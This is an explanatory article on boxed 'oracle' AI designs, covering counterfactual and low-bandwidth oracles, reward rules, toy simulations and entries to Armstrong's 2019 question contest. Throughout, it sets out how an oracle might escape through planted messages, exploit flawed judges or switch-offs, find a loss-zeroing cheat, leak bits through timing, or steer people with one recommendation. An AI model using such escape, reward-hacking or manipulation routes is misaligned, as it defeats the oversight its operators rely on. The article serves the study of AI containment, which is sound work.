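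A low erasure rate also leaves less room for mistakes in the switch-off. Suppose the rate is 1% and an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.9 after an erasure, which makes its expected reward over the whole episode 0.009. Suppose also that the switch-off is flawed, so that an escape message that people read still earns the oracle a reward of 1 with probability δ. Ignoring anything the message might earn after an erasure, its expected reward is 0.99δ, which exceeds 0.009 once δ is above about 0.9%. At an erasure rate of 10%, the threshold for δ is 10%. For an ordinary oracle with the same forecasting ability, it was 90%. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to escape if the switch-off always works, but a small flaw is enough to give a rarely erased one that incentive.

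### Asking for more than one number

Asking several questions in one episode makes better use of each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the reward for m questions as

R = I_E(S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

People read either all the answers or none of them. After an erasure, no answer can affect any outcome, so the oracle does best by answering each question separately with the value it expects if nobody reads the answers. If officials ask for forecasts for 100 districts, one erasure produces 100 scores, although these are less informative than 100 independent scores if the districts tend to have shortages at the same time. The design doesn't limit how much information the answers can carry. People can start another oracle on new questions as soon as the previous one has finished, which happens immediately unless there is an erasure.

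The oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. It outputs a pair (x, o), where x is the outcome and o is the probability it assigns to x. Its reward is I_E S(I_{X=x}, o), where I_{X=x} is 1 if x is the true outcome and 0 otherwise. Because S is a proper scoring rule, the oracle does best by reporting the true probability of whichever x it names. Its expected score is then g(o). If g is increasing, a more likely outcome earns a higher expected score, so the oracle names the most likely one.

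Suppose the question is which of three petrol suppliers will run out first, and their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. With g(o) = o², the expected scores for naming each supplier with its honest probability are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first. With reversed squared error, the scores would be −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, and the oracle would name the supplier least likely to run out first, because its forecast for that supplier is the most certain. The two rules differ only by a term that the oracle normally can't affect, but can affect here because it chooses which event the judge scores.

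### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a simulated market, training an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction is erased, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people read the prediction, investors and customers react to it, and the profit is 70% of 26 − i plus 60% of what the oracle predicted.

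The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the company in question and 0 everywhere else. It learned only from erased episodes. The researchers measured the average squared error separately for erased predictions and predictions that people read, and plotted both against the number of erased episodes.

The error fell to zero only on erased episodes, because the network was learning what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction. Company 20, for example, earns 6 when its prediction is erased, so the trained network predicts 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

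A self-fulfilling prediction o must satisfy o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5. The same calculation gives the following figures for other companies.

| Company | Profit after an erasure, and the trained oracle's prediction | Profit once people read that prediction | Self-fulfilling prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 10 | 16 | 20.8 | 28 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

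When people read a prediction, the profit is 1.3 times what the trained oracle predicted. Its predictions are therefore too low for every company except the last, which earns nothing either way. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error on episodes where people read the answer levels off at about 19. More training can't reduce this error, because the network already gives the answers that maximize its reward.

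The experiment confirms the design's arithmetic but provides little evidence about its safety. The network only had to learn 26 numbers. It had no model of investors and no way to write an escape message, and a formula stood in for the investors. The simulation does show that an oracle can learn its answers entirely from erased episodes and that readers can't treat those answers as forecasts of what will happen next.

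Because erasures are random, they work like a randomised trial of publication. By comparing the judge's records with the outcomes of published forecasts, officials could estimate how far reality tends to depart from the oracle's answers when people read them. In the simulation, they would find a gap of 30%. They couldn't make this estimate for a one-off event because they would have nothing to compare.

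### Two ways of redrawing the design

Causal influence diagrams make an oracle's incentive easier to see. In these diagrams, squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards, and arrows show what influences what. The diagram of an ordinary oracle has an arrow from its answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer, and another from the state of the world to its reward, because the reward depends on what happens. The two arrows form a path, so the oracle can raise its reward by using its answer to change the world.

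*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a counterfactual oracle whose mode is chosen by a biased coin flip. In read mode, the reward is always 0, so the causal diagram has no arrow into the reward. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, so the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world. The judge gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The oracle would still benefit from changing the world in this mode, but it has no means of doing so. The oracle's containment and the judge therefore matter most in reward mode.

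*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the coin with a twin diagram, which shows the real world, where people read the answer, beside a version where nobody does. The answer influences the real world, but the reward depends on the other version. No path leads from the answer through the real world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence what really happens. The diagram leaves out the training procedure and shows what a successful oracle would maximise.

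The conclusion wouldn't follow if a real oracle could affect the judge or the switch-off through a route missing from the diagrams. The 2019 paper on incentives also assumes a perfectly rational agent that reasons about the causal effects of its decisions, and notes that not every agent reasons this way.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) changes the design so that answers are erased only in a model of the world, and people get an answer to every question. His oracle learns a model from past observations and uses an edited copy of it, called the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It looks for the answer that best predicts what happens in the planning world, then displays that answer on a real screen.

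This avoids having to hide answers, but the system must then predict what people do when they see a blank screen, and in the real record they never see one. Holtman suggests that Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures solve this problem by acting as a kind of exploration, in which the system occasionally does something unusual to learn its effects. He also proposes a source of evidence that doesn't require erasing answers. If people read an answer about wheat last March, they learned nothing from it about petrol, so for the petrol question that month is nearly as good as a blank screen.

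That substitution works only if the questions are unrelated. An error could go unnoticed because, without real erasures, nobody can check a forecast against a world in which it went unread. A system could use the planning world for most questions and a few real erasures to test its model.

A more recent proposal drops the special reward and puts the condition in the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", describes asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The question needn't describe the actual world as long as it is internally consistent. According to the paper, if the assumption contradicts everything in the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. It is undefined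 because calculating it means dividing by the probability of the assumption, which would be zero. Actually erasing some answers avoids this problem because the assumption is then sometimes true.

### Whether the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig objects to asking counterfactual questions at all. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody learned its answer, but someone who asks a question and reads the answer is not in that world, and knew this when asking. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world.

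In his example, a founder asks an oracle about her company's chances. He supposes that the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no information, and a counterfactual oracle would report roughly that figure. With the reaction function he chooses, reading "40%" discourages the founder and her investors, and the chance falls to about 31%. If the effect lasts and she asks again, the oracle now reports 31%, and reading that lowers the chance to about 23%. Repeated questions would bring it down towards 10%. Each oracle correctly forecasts what would happen if its answer went unread, and gains nothing from the decline, but the successive answers follow the same path as those of a forecaster that keeps revising its prediction towards a fixed point.

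The opposite reply is strongest for warnings. Holtman argues that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of failing this spring if nobody reads a forecast, and engineers make more repairs when the forecast is higher, so a forecast of p lowers the chance of failure to 0.8 − 0.6p. A counterfactual oracle reports 80%, and the repairs bring the chance down to 32%. The self-fulfilling forecast is 50%, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. It would be accurate, but the dam would have a 50% chance of failing instead of 32%.

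The counterfactual answer suits the engineers because they are deciding whether to change their plans, so they need to know what will happen if they don't. The founder may be asking for the same reason, in which case 40% is a sensible starting point. But an investor who can't influence the company and only wants to know if it will succeed needs a forecast that accounts for how everyone else reacts to it. So does a driver who asks which road will be quiet tomorrow when thousands of other drivers will read the answer. Heitzig's objection holds for the investor and the driver, because a counterfactual oracle can't answer their questions.

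How much the answer misleads its readers depends on the audience. A forecast of the world wheat price that only one farmer reads will be almost exactly right for the world she is in. In the discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant hopes that the effects of reading will generally be small when the oracle isn't aiming for them, while another expects that the predictions could become arbitrarily wrong if enough people see them. Neither the proof nor the experiment settles this, because it depends on how readers respond.

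*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests getting the missing information from a second copy of the AI, which would assess whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm but could not change that answer. In the petrol example, the first copy would report a 20% chance of a shortage. Officials could then ask the second copy how likely a shortage would be if drivers read that forecast but nobody read the second copy's answer, and the correct reply would be 22%. The officials would know the effect of publishing the forecast in advance, and neither copy would have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. However, training the second copy by erasure would require episodes in which drivers read the first forecast and nobody, including the officials, saw the second.

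## The low-bandwidth oracle, limited to a short list of answers

People read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. It can therefore forecast the real world, including the effects of its own forecast, which a counterfactual oracle can't do. Armstrong and his co-author try to make it safe by requiring it to pick one answer from a short list, L, that people draw up beforehand.

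For example, officials might list ten districts and ask which will have the worst petrol shortage next month. The oracle names one. The officials read the answer and act on it however they like. When the month ends, they work out the oracle's reward, which closes the episode.

### Drawing up the list

An oracle limited to a fixed list of answers can't send a message that would free it, even if it can identify that message, unless somebody has put the message on the list by accident.

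People wrote the entries, so the makers can check them without worrying that a superintelligence has hidden something in the wording. They also need to consider what they would do if the oracle chose each entry. A mining company's name is harmless in a directory, but if an oracle chooses it, a fund might put all its money into that company. Checking entries this way is feasible for a list of ten but probably not for a list of a million.

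Keeping the list short is a second protection. In an early draft, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) describes an oracle that tries to pass a six-bit secret key, one of 64 possible keys, to an eavesdropper. Armstrong treats the oracle as safe if it has fewer than 32 possible answers, because no answer could then identify the key, even if the oracle and eavesdropper shared a code. With 32 answers, the oracle could narrow the 64 keys down to two, and the eavesdropper would guess correctly half the time. Armstrong assumes that a guess like this isn't good enough. That assumption is reasonable for a key, but less so for an argument, because a half-persuaded reader may ask another question.

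Instead of writing a list, people could allow any message shorter than the shortest dangerous one. Armstrong thinks this is inefficient, because most short strings are gibberish. A string of ten letters and digits can carry almost 60 bits. If people write 1,000 full-page reports in advance, the oracle's answer carries only about 10 bits, because the oracle chooses only which report people read.

Both methods require an estimate of how long the shortest dangerous message is, and nobody knows. Armstrong points out that it could be tiny if the box has a flaw that a few characters can exploit, or enormous if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each have a veto. The length presumably also depends on the reader and the question. An experiment wouldn't help much, since it would need a highly capable oracle that was trying to get out, and if the oracle succeeded, it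 would cause the accident people wanted to avoid. One entrant in *Contest*, a 2019 post by Armstrong that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, suggested asking the oracle how few bits a malevolent AI would need to do serious harm, but nobody could check the answer.

### What a few bits can buy

An oracle that can send n bits chooses one of 2ⁿ answers. This limits how much more harm it can do than a random choice among those answers would.

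Suppose the list has N answers, and each would give some bad outcome, X, a certain probability if people read it. If people drew an answer at random, the probability of X would be the average of these N probabilities. The largest of them can't exceed their sum, which is N times the average, so even an oracle that picks the most harmful answer can make X at most N times as likely as a random draw would. Each extra bit in the answer doubles that limit. Participants in the discussion of *Contest* use the same measure when they count a doubling of an output's probability as one bit of "optimization power".

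If a random draw from a list of 1,000 answers leads to disaster one time in a million, the worst possible oracle raises the risk to at most one in a thousand. If a random draw from a list of ten leads to disaster one time in ten, the limit is 100%, which is no protection. So a short list is safe only if people would be very comfortable following an entry chosen at random.

A longer list is more useful, but the benefit grows much more slowly than the possible harm. Suppose the entries are research projects and their quality follows a bell curve. The table shows how far the best project on the list would exceed the average one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the projects vary in quality.

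| Answers on the list | Bits | Most the oracle can multiply a risk by | Average lead of the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Going from ten projects to a thousand roughly doubles the benefit of a perfect choice and multiplies the worst-case risk by 100.

These figures are correct only if the oracle has no other way of sending information. In a discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, a 2024 post by Simon Fischer, one participant points out that an oracle can also choose whether to answer at all, which gives it an extra option for every question. If it could also reply at any second of the day, its choice of second would carry about 16 bits, more than its choice from a list of 1,000 answers. People can prevent this by always delivering the answer at a fixed time, as the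 same participant suggests.

A short list limits the oracle's answers but doesn't change how each one is rewarded. In the petrol example, an oracle scored by squared error would still announce a 0% chance of a shortage if officials let it choose only from 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If they removed 0% from the list, it would choose 25%, which happens to be the self-fulfilling forecast. The scoring rule would be the same, so the oracle would be accurate only because of which answers were left.

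### Rewarding the choice

The reward tells the oracle what it is choosing for. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will do best this year. Let r(o) be the final rank of the company that the oracle chose, with 1 for the best. Armstrong suggests the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o))/(|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best company earns the oracle 1, the worst earns 0, and the others are evenly spaced in between. Someone who cares mostly about finding the very best company could use R(o) = 1/r(o) instead.

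The two rewards can lead the oracle to different answers. Suppose there are five companies. One is certain to come second, and another has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last. Under the first reward, the oracle expects 0.75 for naming the steady company and 0.4 for naming the risky one, so it names the steady company. Under the second, it expects 0.5 for the steady company and 0.52 for the risky one, so it names the risky company.

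Shares are easy to rank because the market prices all of them, but most choices have no such measure. If a foundation asks which of 1,000 research projects to fund and then funds only the oracle's choice, it can't tell how well the other 999 would have done. Armstrong proposes funding a second project, chosen at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle if its choice does better.

On average, this gives the oracle the same reward as ranking every project. Suppose the random project is equally likely to be any of the other |L| − 1. If the oracle's choice has rank r, then |L| − r of the others would do worse, so the oracle's choice beats the random project with probability (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1). The foundation can therefore give the same average reward by funding two projects instead of 1,000, as long as funding one project doesn't affect how well the others would do.

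A single comparison is a noisy measure, though. The best of 1,000 projects always beats the random one, but the fiftieth best also beats it about 95% of the time. An oracle that already knows how to maximise its expected reward will still choose the best project, but one that learns from experience would need many comparisons to distinguish the best from the fiftieth best. Rewarding the size of the difference between the chosen project and the random one would make an exceptional project stand out more.

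The foundation's judgement of which project did better can be entirely subjective. According to Armstrong, a capable enough oracle might not need a description of the reward, because it could predict how people will judge the result. In *Contest*, for example, he asks which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight. The oracle loses a point if it names the wrong friend. He never defines "surprise", and hopes to learn something about what he means by it.

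This is much more flexible than the counterfactual oracle, whose judge should be automatic, but it means the person who decides the reward has also read the answer. The oracle earns the most reward by choosing the project the judge will like most, which may be one that looks impressive after a year but leads nowhere. A contest entrant who wanted to use an oracle to guide research admitted that the reward would favour apparent insight over actual insight, and a reply says the problem will remain until people can measure actual insight. Another entrant worried that people would treat a project differently if they knew the oracle had chosen it, and that the oracle would take this into account. A computer could reduce that problem by adding the random project and passing on both names without revealing which one the oracle chose.

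The reward also has to be final before the oracle answers anything else, because an oracle that gained from later episodes could spread a message over many short answers. It could also answer yes-or-no questions correctly for years, then give one false answer when people trusted it with something important. Splitting a long answer among several oracles brings back the same danger unless people settle each oracle's reward before the next one replies. The contest therefore asked entrants to specify how long an episode lasts and how to calculate the reward by the time it ends. Rewarding an answer about the next fifty years requires estimating the result much sooner, and the oracle will aim for whatever that estimate measures.

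### Which questions suit the design

People who read the answer may react in ways that change which answer is best. Armstrong calls a question top-answer-preserving if the answer that would have been best had the oracle given none is still best once the oracle gives it.

Let φ mean that nobody gets an answer. The best answer in that case is the o′ in the list L with the highest E(R(o′) | φ), its expected reward if the oracle stays silent. When people do read the answer, the oracle chooses the o′ in L with the highest E(R(o′) | o′), its expected reward given that people have read it. The question is top-answer-preserving if the same answer is best in both cases.

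Suppose the officials ask which of three petrol suppliers will run out first. The largest supplier has a 50% chance of running out first if nobody gets an answer. The table's third column shows the chances if drivers react mildly to the answer, and the last column shows the chances if they rush to whichever supplier the oracle names.

| Supplier the oracle names | Chance of running out first with no answer | Chance after a mild reaction | Chance after a rush |
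|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 60% |
| Small | 20% | 25% | 90% |

If drivers react mildly, the question is top-answer-preserving, and the oracle names the large supplier. If they rush, the oracle names the small one, because that is the supplier a crowd of worried drivers is most likely to empty. The question and the oracle's reward are the same in both cases, and the answer changes only because the drivers behave differently.

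People can sometimes make a question suitable by controlling how they respond to the answer. In another example from *Contest*, Armstrong gives the oracle a list of 1,000 companies and asks which will rise most in percentage terms. The programmer invests discreetly in the chosen company, so the purchase has little effect on the price. Asking which of ten cities will have the most rain next month doesn't require this precaution, because forecasts don't change the weather.

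Armstrong says that an oracle answering a top-answer-preserving question works much like a counterfactual one, because its answer has little influence on the outcome. The definition doesn't quite guarantee this. If naming the large supplier raised its chance of a shortage from 50% to 95%, it would still be the best answer, even though the oracle would have helped cause the shortage. People also have to know how they would react to every answer on the list, including the ones the oracle never gives. They could estimate this by withholding some answers at random and comparing the results, but not for a one-off question.

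In one of his 2017 simulations, Armstrong used a version of the 26-company market that breaks the condition. Average profits again fall by one unit from each company to the next, from A to Z. The oracle sees 14 of the companies and has to name the most profitable. Every second company, starting with A, earns 10 more if the oracle names it, and the others earn 10 less. Suppose the list runs from B to O. If the oracle gives no answer, B has the highest average profit, at 22. If the oracle names B, B's average profit falls to 12 and the answer is wrong. If the oracle names C, E, G, I or K, that company becomes the most profitable on average. There are therefore five correct answers, and the oracle's choice determines which company comes out on top.

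According to Armstrong, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Suppose regulators list ten healthy banks and ask which will fail this month. Each has a 1% chance of failing if nobody gets an answer, but an 80% chance if the oracle names it, because its depositors would panic. If the oracle gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, its expected reward is 0.8 whichever bank it names. The oracle can only pick a name from a short list, but whichever bank it picks will probably be ruined.

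### Four oracles on one problem

In 2019, Armstrong compared several kinds of oracle on the same forecasting problem. In each round, an oracle publishes a number x between −5 and 5, and the result is a random number whose average, f(x), depends on x. The oracle's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the result. Its expected loss is

(x − f(x))² + g(x)²,

where g(x) is the standard deviation of the result, or how much it varies around its average.

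For a forecast x, the average result is 2x + 2 when x is at most −1, x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1, and −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 when x is above 1. The self-fulfilling forecasts are −2 and 4. The result doesn't vary for forecasts up to −2.5. Its standard deviation is 1 for forecasts above −2.5 and up to 1, and equals the forecast above 1. A forecast of 4 is accurate on average but has an expected loss of 16, because the result's standard deviation is 4. The lowest honest loss is 0.25, at a forecast of −2.5, where the result is always −3.

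Armstrong also added a cheat by setting the loss to zero in a tiny region around 2.5. The cheat represents an output that hacks the system or tricks a person. Without it, a forecast of 2.5 would have an expected loss of about 8.9.

He ran each oracle for 10,000 rounds. The first, which ignores its own influence, starts with a random forecast and then always predicts the average of the results it has seen. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, it settled at 4, with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7%, it fell to the lowest forecast allowed, −5, where the result averages −8 and the loss is 9. Without that limit, it would have kept falling forever. This split is about what one would expect, because forecasts tend to move away from −2 and 70% of the possible starting points lie above it. In both cases, the oracle's loss was lower while it was learning than after it had settled.

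The low-bandwidth oracle could choose only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 rounds trying each in turn, then spent the remaining 9,000 using whichever had the lowest average loss. In 1,000 runs, it settled on −2 in 50.3% and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1. A forecast of −3 always produces a result of −4, so its loss is always exactly 1, while the loss for −2 varies around 1. Which forecast has the lower average after the trials is therefore a matter of chance. The result averages −2 when the forecast is −2 and −4 when it is −3, a large difference to the people affected, but the oracle's expected reward is the same.

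The next oracle worked the same way, except that it could choose from 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. It could have published the best honest forecast, −2.5, but it also found the cheat and published 2.5 in all the remaining rounds.

In each round, the counterfactual oracle's forecast had a one-in-ten chance of being erased. When that happened, people saw 0 instead, and the oracle learned only from those rounds. The result averages 1 when people see 0, so the forecast quickly settled at 1. The cheat didn't help in those rounds, because it only works if people see 2.5.

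Armstrong reports that the counterfactual oracle's loss falls to zero, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because he measures the loss as (x − 1)², which leaves out the result's own variance of 1. On the same scale as the others, the oracle's expected loss after an erasure is 1. When people read its forecast of 1, the result averages 2, and the expected loss is 2.

| Oracle | Forecast it settles on | Average result when people read it | Expected loss |
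|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Ignores its influence (30.7% of runs) | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| 11 answers (50.3% of runs) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 11 answers (49.7% of runs) | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| 101 answers | 2.5 | The cheat makes the forecast look perfect | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 1 after an erasure, 2 when people read it |

The 11-answer oracle avoided the cheat because Armstrong put the cheat between two whole numbers. If he had put it at 2, the shorter list would have failed too. A longer list is more likely to contain a dangerous answer, but the simulation doesn't show how likely this is for a real question. It does show that an oracle can find a cheat without a model of its readers, by trying each answer a few times and keeping the best.

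### When people can't write the list

For some tasks, such as designing a drug or writing a program, people can't list the possible answers because they don't know any. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a way of limiting the oracle's choice in these cases. People ask for any output that is good enough, but add an arbitrary requirement that only about one output in m meets. They choose m so that few good outputs remain and probably no dangerous ones do.

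Suppose a trillion possible designs would be good enough, and 1,000 of them contain a hidden danger. If the extra requirement rules out all but one design in 100 billion, about ten good designs remain on average, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is about one in 100 million. The oracle then has roughly as much choice as it would with a list of ten, but nobody has to write the list. People usually won't know how many good designs there are, so they could start with a very strict requirement and relax it until the oracle finds one. Fischer warns that this is dangerous if the oracle withholds answers, because it can wait until the requirement is loose enough to let a harmful design through.

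In the discussion of the post, the commenter Gwern objects that even one bit could be enough. In Gwern's example, an oracle planning a cure for cancer has to choose between two database programs that would work equally well. One has careless default security settings, so choosing it will probably let outsiders copy the oracle. The plan contains nothing suspicious, and the oracle has made only one yes-or-no choice.

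Another participant replies that Gwern's example lets the oracle choose which bit to control. If two designs remain under Fischer's method, the oracle chooses between two complete, randomly selected designs, which are unlikely to differ in exactly the way it needs. This answers the example well, but Gwern's broader point is that many ordinary plans are already insecure. If half of all acceptable plans would let the oracle leak, a random plan would leak 50% of the time, and an oracle choosing between two could raise this to 75%. If one plan in 100 million is dangerous, a choice between two raises the risk only to about two in 100 million.

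The disagreement is therefore mostly about how common dangerous answers are among the acceptable ones. Fischer thinks they are rare for modest goals, and that people can handle ordinary security failures by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet. Another commenter doubts that they are rare for any goal ambitious enough to protect the world from hostile AI, because such plans usually involve technology that could also be used to take over the world.

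### A short answer to a weighty question

Armstrong's 2013 chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, noted that an oracle limited to a few replies can still push human development in a particular direction through the content of those replies. This could be a serious problem for one contest entry, which proposed giving an oracle a list of possible courses of action, following the one it picked, and later rewarding it according to how good people judged the consequences to be.

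A participant in the discussion of *Contest* imagines that a hostile AI is about to emerge and that one course of action on the list would stop it. Suppose the list has ten courses, and people would give the oracle a reward of 0.9 for recommending the one that works. If the hostile AI wins, it takes control of the oracle's reward and sets it to 1. The oracle therefore recommends one of the other nine courses. It doesn't need to send a secret message or persuade anyone, and its answer looks like ordinary advice.

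The limit based on a random draw gives no protection here, since a random pick would also miss the right course nine times out of ten. Avoiding one entry in ten takes only about 0.15 bits. The harm is greatest if people would have chosen correctly on their own. If they had a 60% chance of picking the right course, following an oracle that avoids it reduces that chance to zero.

The example depends on the hostile AI winning before the episode ends and choosing to give the oracle its maximum reward. A short episode makes the first condition less likely, and the second is far from certain. Even without a hostile AI, the oracle could give bad advice on an important question by recommending a course of action whose results look good when they are judged but turn out badly later.

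Another entrant suggested asking the oracle whether to release an AI that people already believe is safe. A participant replied that there is no obvious way to reward a correct answer, and added, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." If acting on a wrong "yes" would be catastrophic, limiting the oracle to "yes" or "no" does not make it safe.

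## The 2019 contest for questions worth asking

Both designs restrict what people can ask, so on 31 July 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would get useful work out of either one without adding risk. People entered by commenting under his announcement, *Contest*, and criticised one another's entries there.

### Rules and prizes

Armstrong offered $350 for the best question for each kind of oracle and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Anyone could enter as often as they liked until 31 August had ended everywhere in the world. After seeing some of the entries, he required entrants to settle the oracle's reward within the episode and let them run the oracle only once per episode. Entrants had to justify using several oracles on one problem.

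Some entrants misunderstood the designs. Armstrong (2019), in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, reminded them that every question needs an automated way of checking the answer. One person had submitted several questions, such as which global risk people neglect. Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle couldn't answer any of them without a list to choose from, and that putting them to a counterfactual oracle with unrestricted answers would be highly dangerous. Both winning low-bandwidth entries rely on human judges, so he didn't apply the requirement for automated checking strictly in that category.

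In a comment on the reminder, Wei Dai, who submitted at least eleven entries, suggested paying for good criticism as well, since someone who had found a flaw but entered nothing had no financial reason to point it out. Armstrong liked the idea. He announced the results in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, and two of the smaller prizes went to people who had found problems.

| Prize | Winner | Reason |
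|---|---|---|
| $350 (counterfactual) | Wei Dai | Several entries that use an oracle to speed up human work |
| $350 (low-bandwidth), joint | Wei Dai and William_S | A search for crimes, and criticism of plans |
| $150 | cousin_it | The "bucket chain", a flaw that appears when the periods oracles predict overlap |
| $50 | evhub | A plan for iterated amplification |
| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of evhub's plan |
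| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
| $25 | romeostevensit | A thorough outline of the issues around oracles |

Gurkenglas wanted a graph of how well an ideal predictor would have predicted the historical record. This predictor starts with every possible hypothesis and favours simple ones. If the curve became a straight line almost immediately, the predictor had probably inferred the laws of the universe and was simulating everything that followed. Armstrong found this fascinating but had no idea how to make it precise.

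### Predicting what people would have produced

Wei Dai's first entry proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum during some future period. The forum is a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. After an erasure, researchers keep writing as usual. When the period ends, a machine-learning model compares the oracle's posts with the ones readers voted highest, and the oracle's reward depends on how similar they are.

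If the oracle predicts the posts researchers would write over the next month, they get a month of ideas today. They can build on these and ask again, and the next answer will predict what they would write after reading the first batch. Wei Dai thought this was safe because the oracle would only show people posts like those they would have written themselves.

The weakest part is the judge, the model that measures similarity. An oracle might write text that exploits a fault in it, and Wei Dai said that people might have to fall back on a simpler measure. Chris Leong, another participant, asked what would happen if a different AI would have written some of the posts to manipulate people. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a research team instead. A year later, people on the public forum were discussing the dangers of asking a language model for much the same thing.

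Armstrong concluded that the best counterfactual entries all had the oracle say what people would have achieved if they had done the work. One reason is that somebody has to produce the material for scoring an erased answer. A newcomer to the discussion asked whether an oracle could explain how important coffee is to the US economy. A participant answered that people could commit to paying an expert to write the best possible essay after an erasure, and reward the oracle according to how closely its essay matched the expert's. At an erasure rate of 1%, the expert would write about one essay for every 99 that people could read from the oracle. An oracle that had to learn the task from 1,000 scored examples would still need 1,000 expert essays first. The participant also noted that the oracle's essays would be no better than a person's.

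Wei Dai extended his idea to any future publication, such as a newspaper or a scientific journal, which people could use to prepare for disasters, advance research or make money. He also proposed having an oracle predict crimes and comparing its answer mechanically with a database of those that later occurred. He pointed out that in both entries the oracle would not predict an event that destroyed it or its judge, since no reward could follow. If there were a 2% chance of a disaster next year that would destroy the judge, and a 5% chance of a serious disaster that wouldn't, the oracle would put the risk at about 5%, when the true figure is 7%.

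One participant suggested giving the oracle its reward immediately, as if an attack had happened, and correcting the reward later if the judge was still running. Wei Dai replied that this might work if people could program the oracle to care about its reward directly, but that a trained oracle would learn only from cases it had survived. He then realised that it could still learn to forecast failed attacks. People could treat such a forecast as a warning, as long as they remembered that the attack might well succeed.

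In cousin_it's entry, the person asking commits to waiting a week if the oracle stays silent, then writing the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle predicts that message today. The message could contain scientific papers, the locations of disasters or winning lottery numbers, so the person doesn't have to know in advance what to ask. The lottery numbers probably wouldn't work, because reading the message changes the following week in many small ways, and small changes can alter which balls a lottery machine draws. The entry didn't say how to score the prediction, and judging whether two long messages are similar raises the same difficulty as judging forum posts. cousin_it also warned against relaying messages from further ahead, and this warning earned the $150.

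The Metaculus entry needs no judgement of similarity. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. The entrant proposed asking the oracle to forecast every question on the site due to be settled before a certain date. After an erasure, the oracle's score is the number of points it would have earned. Every erasure would produce many scores, and the site already has a way of settling each question. However, people can only learn about events that somebody has already asked about, and publishing forecasts of political events might change those events.

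A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, proposed a similar arrangement with yes-or-no questions. He warned that very specific questions can reward useless accuracy. In the tournament, most forecasters thought that two countries wouldn't make a lasting peace, so they gave a peace treaty a low probability. The countries signed a treaty that collapsed two days later, and the forecasters lost points. His version also has a flaw, because after an erasure people would read the oracle's forecasts once the events were over and then calculate its reward. If the oracle could write anything besides percentages, it could include an escape message, and people would read it before the reward was set.

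### Letting a predicted committee act

Wei Dai's most ambitious counterfactual entry, "Superintelligent Agents", asks the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next. People or machines then carry out the recommendation. If the answer is erased instead, the real committee meets, and the oracle's answer is scored against its decision.

The committee can also recommend asking the oracle more questions, such as what would happen if somebody took each of many possible actions. The oracle then predicts what the committee would choose if it knew all the predicted consequences. Wei Dai noted that this would produce something like a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of options instead of always taking the best one.

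This gives the oracle's owners a system that acts quickly and draws on the committee's judgement without waiting for it to meet. It also brings back most of the risk the box was meant to prevent, because the answers now lead straight to actions. Wei Dai compared the entry with cousin_it's and said the main difference was that cousin_it kept a real person between the oracle's answer and the world.

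Another drawback of the questions about consequences is that somebody has to take action X after an erasure and record what happens. If the committee asks about 200 actions at an erasure rate of 1%, people will have to take two of them on average, so the committee can't safely ask about an action it would refuse to take. The same applies to another of Wei Dai's entries, in which the oracle predicts how a person or computer would respond to a hacking attempt, because people have to make the attempt after an erasure.

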